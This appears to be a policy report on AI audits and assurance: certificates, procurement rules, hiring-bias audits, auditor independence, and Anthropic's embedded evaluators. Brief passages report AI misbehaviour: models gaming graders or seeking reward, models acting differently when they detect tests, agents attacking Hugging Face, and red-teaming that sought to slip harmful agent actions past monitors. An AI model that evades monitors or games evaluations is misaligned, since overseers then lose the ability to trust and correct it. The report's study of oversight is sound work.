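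Discourse (2026), a company that makes software for online forums, has published a Type 2 report covering June 2025 to May 2026. The report contains the auditor's opinion, a description of the system and about 32 pages of test tables. Such tables typically list each control, how the auditor tested it and any problems found. A customer can therefore learn, for example, that a company was slow to close the accounts of former employees.

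| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI work | How it protects systems and data |
| Who checks | A certification body | An accounting firm |
| What the buyer usually sees | The certificate and its scope | The opinion, the tests and any failures |
| Period | Three years, with yearly checks | A past period, often a year |
| Tests of model behaviour | None | None |

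SOC 2 reports are more useful to a careful buyer, since they show the auditor's work. But that work concerns security, so an AI company could have an excellent report and a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

### Certificates without much checking

In a March 2026 article, deepdelver accused Delve of giving customers fabricated audit evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The article also alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, and that more than 99% of its clients used two audit firms that approved almost anything. Delve had told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

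Delve denies this. It says that independent auditors write the final opinions and that the supposed evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stresses that the allegations remain unproven.

The prices deepdelver reports should have worried a buyer in any case. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 and added ISO 27001, a security-management standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testing, that would have been $30 an hour for skilled work. According to deepdelver, the customer received only an automated scan, although a penetration test was listed on its public security page.

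The profession's own warnings are better evidence of a wider problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, as saying that some firms rely too heavily on outside software and don't apply the judgement the standards require. The AICPA has an interest in protecting SOC 2's reputation, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

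The AICPA now tells the accountants who review other firms' work to look for risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that are identical across a firm's audits. Reviewers who suspect a problem may compare about five audits from different partners at the same firm. Since June 2026, AICPA staff have planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose which audits to examine.

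Buyers can make some of the same checks. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* warns that vague descriptions of tests may mean shallow testing, and that questioning staff gives weaker evidence than inspecting records or repeating a sample of transactions. KPMG sells these audits, but the advice is sensible.

Delve also offered help with ISO/IEC 42001, according to its marketplace listing. The detailed allegations concern SOC 2, but AI certificates create similar incentives. The vendor wants a certificate quickly to close a sale, and the certifier wants the vendor to come back next year.

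An older case shows that a certifier can also miss a fault the company hides. The French manufacturer PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits over ten years, all announced in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. An auditor who reviews an AI developer's procedures but never tests the model could similarly miss a fault.

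### What the American government asks for

The main federal rule on buying language models is a White House budget office memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It instructs agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In every request for offers, an agency must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data (often called a model card), guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. The leading developers already produce all of these, so the rule creates little new work for them.

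If agencies think a planned use needs it, they can ask for more, such as the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, or scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous questions. The vendor can run these tests itself. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. He also tells them to write contracts they can end if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

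The memo encourages buyers of national security systems to follow it but doesn't require them to. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, which makes it a poor basis for a testing business. Agencies were supposed to update their buying policies by 11 March 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its letter on the subject in May.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for federal agencies, has since written a contract clause for language models. Industry strongly resisted the first draft, so GSA published a milder one in June 2026. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the final text around the start of October with some of the changes industry had requested, and it took effect on October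 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft applied when a language model processed government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors. Contractors had to keep models from training on the data and ensure that developers followed the neutrality principles when building and monitoring the models. They did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

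The draft also required the main contractor to pass certain duties on to the companies that develop, host, adapt and deliver the model. This matters because agencies often buy AI from a reseller that knows little about how the model works. If GSA wanted to require outside tests, it could use the same chain of contracts to reach the developer.

Federal agencies do consider how AI behaves when tested, but they mostly run the tests themselves. An April 2025 White House memo requires them to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can compare models, review their security and check their performance. Bordoloi (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies used it and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

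The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates advanced models, has agreed to help with USAi's tests, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. GSA expects CAISI to provide tools, help choose benchmarks and support trials in agencies' real work. An agency could use these tests to find out which model summarises benefit claims most accurately, but they are less likely to show whether a model would behave differently if it had no sign that it was being monitored.

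### California, the EU and the UK

A 2026 California executive order requires AI vendors that want state contracts to address risks including bias, civil rights violations and harmful content (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). A vendor could meet this requirement with a written account of its safeguards, so the order will create demand for product tests only if state purchasing staff also ask for test results.

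The EU's model contract clauses are more specific. Public bodies can choose to add them to a contract, using a full version for high-risk systems or a lighter one for others. The full version, last revised in March 2025, turns many of the AI Act's duties into promises to the customer, covering risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. It also gives the customer a right to audit. A city council buying hiring software can therefore use the clauses to demand this work now, although the law will not require it until December 2027.

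Britain's Ministry of Defence comes closest to asking for evidence about a system as a whole. Its suppliers have long had to provide safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, the ministry also expects teams to test AI and manage its risks throughout its life.

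A safety case for a drone that identifies vehicles might include error rates in fog, at night and when vehicles are camouflaged. It would probably contain little about the goals of a general-purpose model, unless that model controlled the drone. The British intelligence agencies publish much less about what they require from suppliers.

| Buyer | Documents | Process certificates | Measured behaviour |
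|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, under Vought's memo | Required | Not required | Optional, from the vendor's own tests |
| US agencies using USAi | Some | Not the main purpose | Agencies test models themselves |
| California | Probably the main evidence | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU bodies using the full model clauses | Required | Quality procedures, but no certificate | Accuracy tests, with a right to audit |
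| UK Ministry of Defence | Required | Varies by contract | Expected for the intended use |

### Could large customers insist on frontier audits?

Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits of frontier developers into their purchasing rules, with stricter terms for health and defence. The audits would cover misuse, security, social harms and unintended behaviour, including harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal. A contract on these terms would require much more than a management certificate and would fund some alignment evaluations at level 5.

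One paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on what the company tells them. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The top two aren't yet feasible, so a buyer writing a contract today could realistically ask for one of the lower two.

Cloud computing is a good precedent. Through a programme called FedRAMP, US federal agencies have for years required cloud companies to pass a security assessment, normally by an outside assessor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google went through it because they wanted the government's business.

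GSA, however, weakened its clause after industry objected. The first draft would have required contractors to use only American AI and would have let the government use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models and limited the government's licence to the work in the contract. A supermarket chain has less bargaining power than the federal government, so it is unlikely to get a frontier developer to accept an audit on its terms.

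The small number of developers limits what buyers can demand. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes a Pentagon agreement with eight vendors, some of which may not train frontier models, for AI in classified settings. Suppose a department has five suitable developers and only one has passed an audit. If the department makes the audit compulsory next month, the only eligible bidder could charge almost any price. Announcing the rule two years ahead would preserve competition if three developers passed in time.

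A large buyer can have bargaining power even when it has few suppliers to choose from. If their models are similar, a developer that refuses an audit may lose the contract to one that accepts. Federal buyers have also shown that they will give up a leading supplier. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places GSA's first draft just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which followed a dispute over military uses of the company's models. But the government was defending its freedom to use the technology, and there is no sign that it would risk losing a leading supplier to get better safety evidence.

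The price of an audit should be a smaller obstacle. If an audit costs $2 million, the illustrative figure used earlier for Illinois, a contract that earned the developer $20 million in profit would easily justify one, but a customer paying $500,000 a year would not. Small customers could benefit from a report that a larger one had demanded, but this gives each of them a reason to wait for another customer to demand it.

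Developers worry more about delay and about exposing trade secrets. An independent auditor can help protect those secrets by examining confidential material and giving the customer only the conclusions.

A group of large buyers, led by a government and with a deadline at least a year away, could probably make audits at the lower two levels a normal condition of sale, though a single company probably could not. Illinois will make this easier from 2028, because most leading developers will then have an auditor's report that customers can ask to read in full under a confidentiality agreement. A customer that wants to know whether the model is safe will have to ask for a more demanding audit.

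## Do required audits find real faults?

Required audits find more real faults when the company does not choose its own auditor and someone rechecks the auditor's work. Few audits meet either condition. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but researchers who searched for the results found hardly any. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories wrongly reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit, and an experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors removed most of those false reports. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI companies, so applying these results to frontier developers takes some guesswork.

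### How New York measures bias

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor may charge a fee, but must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no other financial stake in the employer or vendor.

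The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software shortlists 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 210 of 1,000 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70. If the software scores applicants instead of shortlisting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

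American federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using software that scores 0.70 if the employer publishes the figure.

City rules also let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a fault. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 500 men and 500 women, and each shortlists 150 of the men. The first shortlists 90 women, so its selection rate for women is 0.60 times its rate for men. The second shortlists 165 women. Together they shortlist 300 of the 1,000 men and 255 of the 1,000 women, so the combined ratio is 0.85 and the problem at the first employer no longer shows.

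The impact ratio is easier to calculate and recheck than most tests of AI. But software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0, so a good ratio is no evidence that the software chooses the right people. The law also doesn't require any check for bias by age or disability.

### Why silence told the public nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices for 13 (3.3%).

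The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software at all, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had made some employers cautious about it. Others may use it but have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and that employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. A company whose recruiters glance at each CV after the software has ranked it could argue that the recruiters make the decision.

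An outsider can learn little from a missing audit when few employers publish them. Suppose 40 of 100 employers use a covered tool. If all 40 published audits, an applicant would know that the other 60 did not use a covered tool. If only five publish, 35 of the 95 employers without a published audit use one, so a missing audit lowers the chance that an employer uses a covered tool only from 40% to 37%.

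The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Wright and colleagues cited other research suggesting that many hiring tools fall below the 0.8 threshold, and inferred that employers were more likely to post good results than bad ones. A published ratio of 0.70 could attract a discrimination suit. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers thought lawyers might therefore advise a client that breaking the audit law was safer.

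The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and the law counts each day of unaudited use as a separate violation. An employer fined the maximum would owe $20,000 after two weeks and nearly $550,000 after a year. An audit would probably cost less than that, so employers would have good reason to buy one if they expected the city to catch them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of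 complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks.

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Like applicants, city officials could not tell what an employer's silence meant. Waiting for complaints does not help much, because applicants who were never told about the software have no reason to complain about it. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, which may improve enforcement. But New York's experience so far is better evidence about how companies avoid audits than about whether auditors find bias.

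### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors themselves comes from environmental regulation. Since 1996 the more polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure its emissions.

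The written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report, and a factory that submitted no audit could have its water and electricity cut off.

Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than an honest auditor would have to spend on visits and laboratory tests. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

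Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It included all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four differences:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
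- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the same technical staff also repeated some of those auditors' readings, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

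Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a factory that seemed to comply by a wide margin would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for the factories that had not hired them, so differences in skill or character can't explain the result. The firms could apparently measure pollution accurately all along, and did so when they had a financial reason to.

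About six months after the last audit, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and these factories now expected the regulator to receive accurate figures.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Although an AI auditor in California is unlikely to invent a reading for $200, any auditor whose client can replace it has the same commercial reason to please that client as the auditors in Gujarat had.

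### What financial auditing adds

Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors too, and the accounting profession has had more than a century to deal with the consequences. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying their auditors but restricted the other services that auditors could sell them. The Act also created a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to decide who may audit listed companies, inspect the auditors' work and fine auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not agree.

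The Board's inspections resemble the repeated readings in Gujarat. Its staff estimated that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But even with detailed standards, licensed staff and a real danger of lawsuits, auditors still do a lot of weak work, and someone has to check their files to find it.

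Credit ratings give more direct evidence about the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. This finding fits the Gujarat result, but it is a correlation, and a rating is an opinion about the future rather than a check on the past.

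### Who chooses and pays an AI auditor

Frontier developers will mostly choose and pay their own auditors. The Illinois law allows this and bans only fees that depend on the result. That ban would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor could lose a client over an unfavorable report even if the fee did not depend on the result.

The pressure to keep clients could be stronger in AI auditing than in pollution auditing, because there are so few clients. An audit team in Gujarat could have up to 15 factories as clients, and a team with 15 would lose about 7% of its work if one left. An AI auditor with two frontier developers as clients would lose half.

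Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to observe a waiting period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would carry out or insure such audits, so they have an interest in more audits, though less obviously in these restrictions.

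An honest auditor can still miss a fault if the company decides what the auditor sees. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) defined by Brundage and colleagues therefore differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. The table illustrates how an auditor might check, at each level, a developer's claim that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust |
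|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests the monitoring system for a few weeks, using records the company supplies | The records are complete, and the company really uses this system |
| AAL-2 | Also interviews staff, reads confidential records and examines how the whole company manages its agents | Nobody has altered or withheld important records |
| AAL-3 | Takes its own samples from the company's computers and keeps checking as they change | The company is not carrying out an elaborate deception |
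| AAL-4 | Also confirms that no agents are running on computers outside the monitoring system | Very little about the company's honesty |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. Even at AAL-4, the public would have to trust the auditor. The auditor's independence matters more at higher levels, because fewer outsiders can see enough to contradict a mistaken or dishonest report.

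Conclusions also go out of date as models change, so the paper recommends that each finding list the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold. An annual audit, like the one in Illinois, could be out of date for most of the year unless someone keeps checking between audits.

### The proposal to put evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more ambitious proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants every frontier developer to permanently host a team of outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

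Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide coordination. If companies promise to slow down, someone has to be able to tell whether they have. His immediate reasons were the increasing use of AI to build better AI and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic's own model and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the essay's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with a company laptop can look for what the reports leave out.

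Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for others. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started work. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes the terms. The evaluators have desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same tools as its own risk staff. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can insist on removing information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

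Anthropic has also hired a commercial evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to pay for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

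Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money. Accenture as a whole could probably meet the financial test. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would be about 0.3% of the consultancy's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But it could be a large part of the evaluation unit's income, and its managers would know that. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a wider interest in staying on good terms with developers.

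### What METR has found so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic are voluntary, but they are the closest thing to a test of what better access achieves. In May 2026, before it had any embedded staff, METR (2026) assessed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's sample and question wording were too weak to show much about the overall level of risk.

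This was a real fault, and METR found it mainly by reading the argument critically. An expert who is free to disagree publicly can be useful even with limited access.

In another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They describe the work as fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. They had agreed to it under older terms that let Anthropic redact or block the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers know this only because METR told them, and they would not normally learn of a review that a company had blocked.

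In November METR published two results from work with much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July. But METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a reviewer who only wanted to please the company would have left out.

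METR published the other result, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with large gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers most want to see evidence when it is ambiguous, and METR said that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

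### Capture, redaction and the lack of a veto

Critics worry that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will start to think like them, which academics call cultural capture. This can happen without bribery. An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers every day may come to share their view of which risks are serious, and may not want to embarrass people who have been helpful. Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company, or fear losing access if they are too harsh.

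Amodei's comparison with banks supports this worry. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the Columbia professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, says that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses and that after a crisis people often accuse them of having been too close to the banks (CNBC, relayed by 凤凰网 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026).

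Hill's larger objection is that embedded AI evaluators lack the power of bank supervisors. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. Embedded evaluators can investigate and report, but they can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks that if the company also chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

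Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security firm XBOW and tests unreleased models for several developers, accepts that evaluators have no veto. But he says they can record risks that the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. That is useful, especially if the record could later reach a court or a regulator. Amodei now also wants legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. Unlike a company's voluntary promise, a law could attach penalties to the evaluators' findings.

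The usual answer to capture is to let outsiders see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether evaluators did a good job, but that other scientists can recognise careless or overly friendly evaluators if they publish their methods and data. Cotra works at METR, so others could judge her own employer by the standard she proposes.

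Redaction weakens this reply, as the November assessment shows. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR's right to describe the gaps lets readers know how much they are missing, but they still can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

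Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial solution: give the public a redacted report, and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A second set of evaluators could also see the full version. More people could then catch a mistake without telling competitors anything.

Cotra also doubts that auditing is the right model yet, because developers' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She would prefer evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the science, as well as doubts about evaluators' independence. If the doubts about the science are justified, even a fully independent auditor could give a confident answer to a badly posed question.

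### The design features the evidence favours

Someone other than the company should decide whether it needs an audit. New York could require every large employer to sign a statement about whether it uses a covered tool, with a penalty for lying. A missing audit from an employer that reported using one would then suggest a violation. Deciding who needs an audit is easier for frontier AI, because few companies are large enough to qualify and Illinois will publish a list of them.

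The Gujarat results support preventing companies from choosing their auditors or controlling the auditors' fees. A public body could collect a levy from frontier developers, use it to pay auditors, and assign them by lottery, excluding any with a conflict of interest. With only three or four capable auditors, the lottery would not be very random, but it would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor that gave it bad news. The public body would need protection from lobbying, since developers would have a strong incentive to try to influence it instead of the auditors.

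A separate team should repeat part of the audit work without warning. For example, suppose ten audits cost $2 million each and thorough rechecks of two of them cost $1 million each. The rechecks would add 10% to the total cost. California's planned register of auditors would be a good place to publish the results. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so evaluators need records of ordinary use as well as the power to choose their own tests.

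Staff embedded in a company for a long time can learn things that a visitor would miss, but they are more exposed to capture. To limit this risk, auditors could be rotated every year or two and their conclusions reviewed by people who have never worked on site, which would keep most of the benefit of embedding them. The evidence for rotation comes more from experience in banking and accounting than from experiments. Gujarat's old audit system already had a three-year limit, and it did not prevent false reports.

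Somebody must also be able to act on what the auditor finds. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution when accurate figures reached a regulator that was willing to punish the worst polluters. An embedded evaluator who reports only to the public can only embarrass the company. That may be enough to change the behavior of a company that sells itself on safety, but it is less likely to work on others.

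Paying auditors for accuracy will be the hardest feature to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney again within weeks. If an AI auditor concludes that a model has no hidden goals, nobody can yet run a second test that would settle whether that is true. Until better methods exist, a pool could pay auditors for accuracy on work that others can repeat, such as counting security failures or confirming that a promised test took place, and pay a flat fee for judgements about alignment.

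## Does any of this money reach alignment research?

Some of it does, but not much. Laws and contracts help pay for alignment evaluations, and the EU has bought a little work on new methods. Donors still pay for much of the outside research behind them. Developers have far more money than either, so new rules could matter most by changing what developers' own researchers work on, though there is little sign of that so far.

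### When a buyer needs something new

Money spent on assurance pays people to apply known methods unless those methods don't satisfy the buyer, in which case it can pay for research. An employer in New York needs an impact ratio, which an auditor can calculate in a spreadsheet, so a bigger market for bias audits means more of the same calculations. But if the EU's AI Office refused to accept any existing test of whether a model would resist shutdown, developers would have a reason to look for a better one.

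Developers would also have cheaper options than funding alignment research. Suppose an existing test costs $200,000 to run and a more reliable one would cost $5 million to develop. A developer whose regulator accepts the existing test has no commercial reason to fund the new one. If the regulator rejects the existing test, and each month of delay costs the developer $20 million, the research is cheap by comparison. Even then, the developer might instead spend $1 million on restricting what the model can do. Because alignment research is a public good, it might also wait for a university to publish a better test. Compliance money therefore reaches level 6 only if the buyer rejects both the existing test and the cheaper substitutes for a new one.

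### Who pays the evaluators

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its donors include several foundations, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute has also given it money. METR accepts no money from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier developers' employees, but it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control.

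Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to be aligned, has moved in the other direction. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. Philanthropy still supports part of its work, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records an earlier grant of $2,178,700. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

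Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, gets about 20% of its funding from earned revenue, according to its donation appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*. The appeal set a target of $11 million for the year. The AI Office is one of Transluce's customers.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded to promote audits of frontier developers, depends on donations. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists donors including the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the AI insurer AIUC, and several current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides most of the money. AIUC's gift is a rare case of an insurer helping to pay for research on audits, although AIUC also sells certificates and would benefit if audits became more common.

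| Organisation | Donors and investors | Governments | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, its main source | UK support; a small AI Office contract | No money; free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Investors and some philanthropy | No figures published | Fees at market rates |
| Transluce | Most of its funding | AI Office contract | Possibly part of its earned revenue |
| AVERI | Donations | None listed | Offers of free model use |
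| Accenture | Its own capital | None for this work | Fees from Anthropic |

Apollo is a commercial company that grew out of research on deceptive models and now needs customers. Accenture, also a commercial company, already has them in almost every industry and is building an evaluation business with Anthropic.

None of these organisations says how much of its income comes from compliance demand. The AI Office contracts are the clearest case of such income, because the AI Act created both the buyer and its need for the work. Fees from developers are harder to classify, because developers were hiring evaluators before the laws applied.

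### Paid alignment evaluations

Compliance money reaches alignment work most directly when a developer hires someone to test its model or the safeguards around it. Apollo Research has recently tested the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their coding agents. Anthropic's system allows or blocks an agent's next action, and Apollo's staff looked for ways to get harmful actions past it. They did the same for OpenAI in September 2026, found vulnerabilities and are helping to fix them.

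This is mostly level 5 work. It becomes research when evaluators can no longer tell what a good result means. Apollo noticed that frontier models were visibly misbehaving less often, which could mean that they were better aligned or that they had learned what their graders reward. It developed a way to distinguish these explanations and found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, made models more inclined to seek the reward itself, a finding any developer can use.

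A customer who wanted only a passing result would have had no reason to pay for the extra study. Apollo is funded by a mixture of fees, investment and philanthropy, so it is hard to say who did pay. But evaluators who work with frontier models every week are well placed to notice when a method stops working, and that is probably the main benefit to research of paid evaluations.

### Developers' work on their own frameworks

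Developers also pay their own staff to meet the frameworks that the EU and California require and Illinois soon will. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets "baseline legal requirements", including the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. OpenAI says its separate Preparedness Framework is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and can go beyond the law. The company evidently sees compliance and research as overlapping but different jobs.

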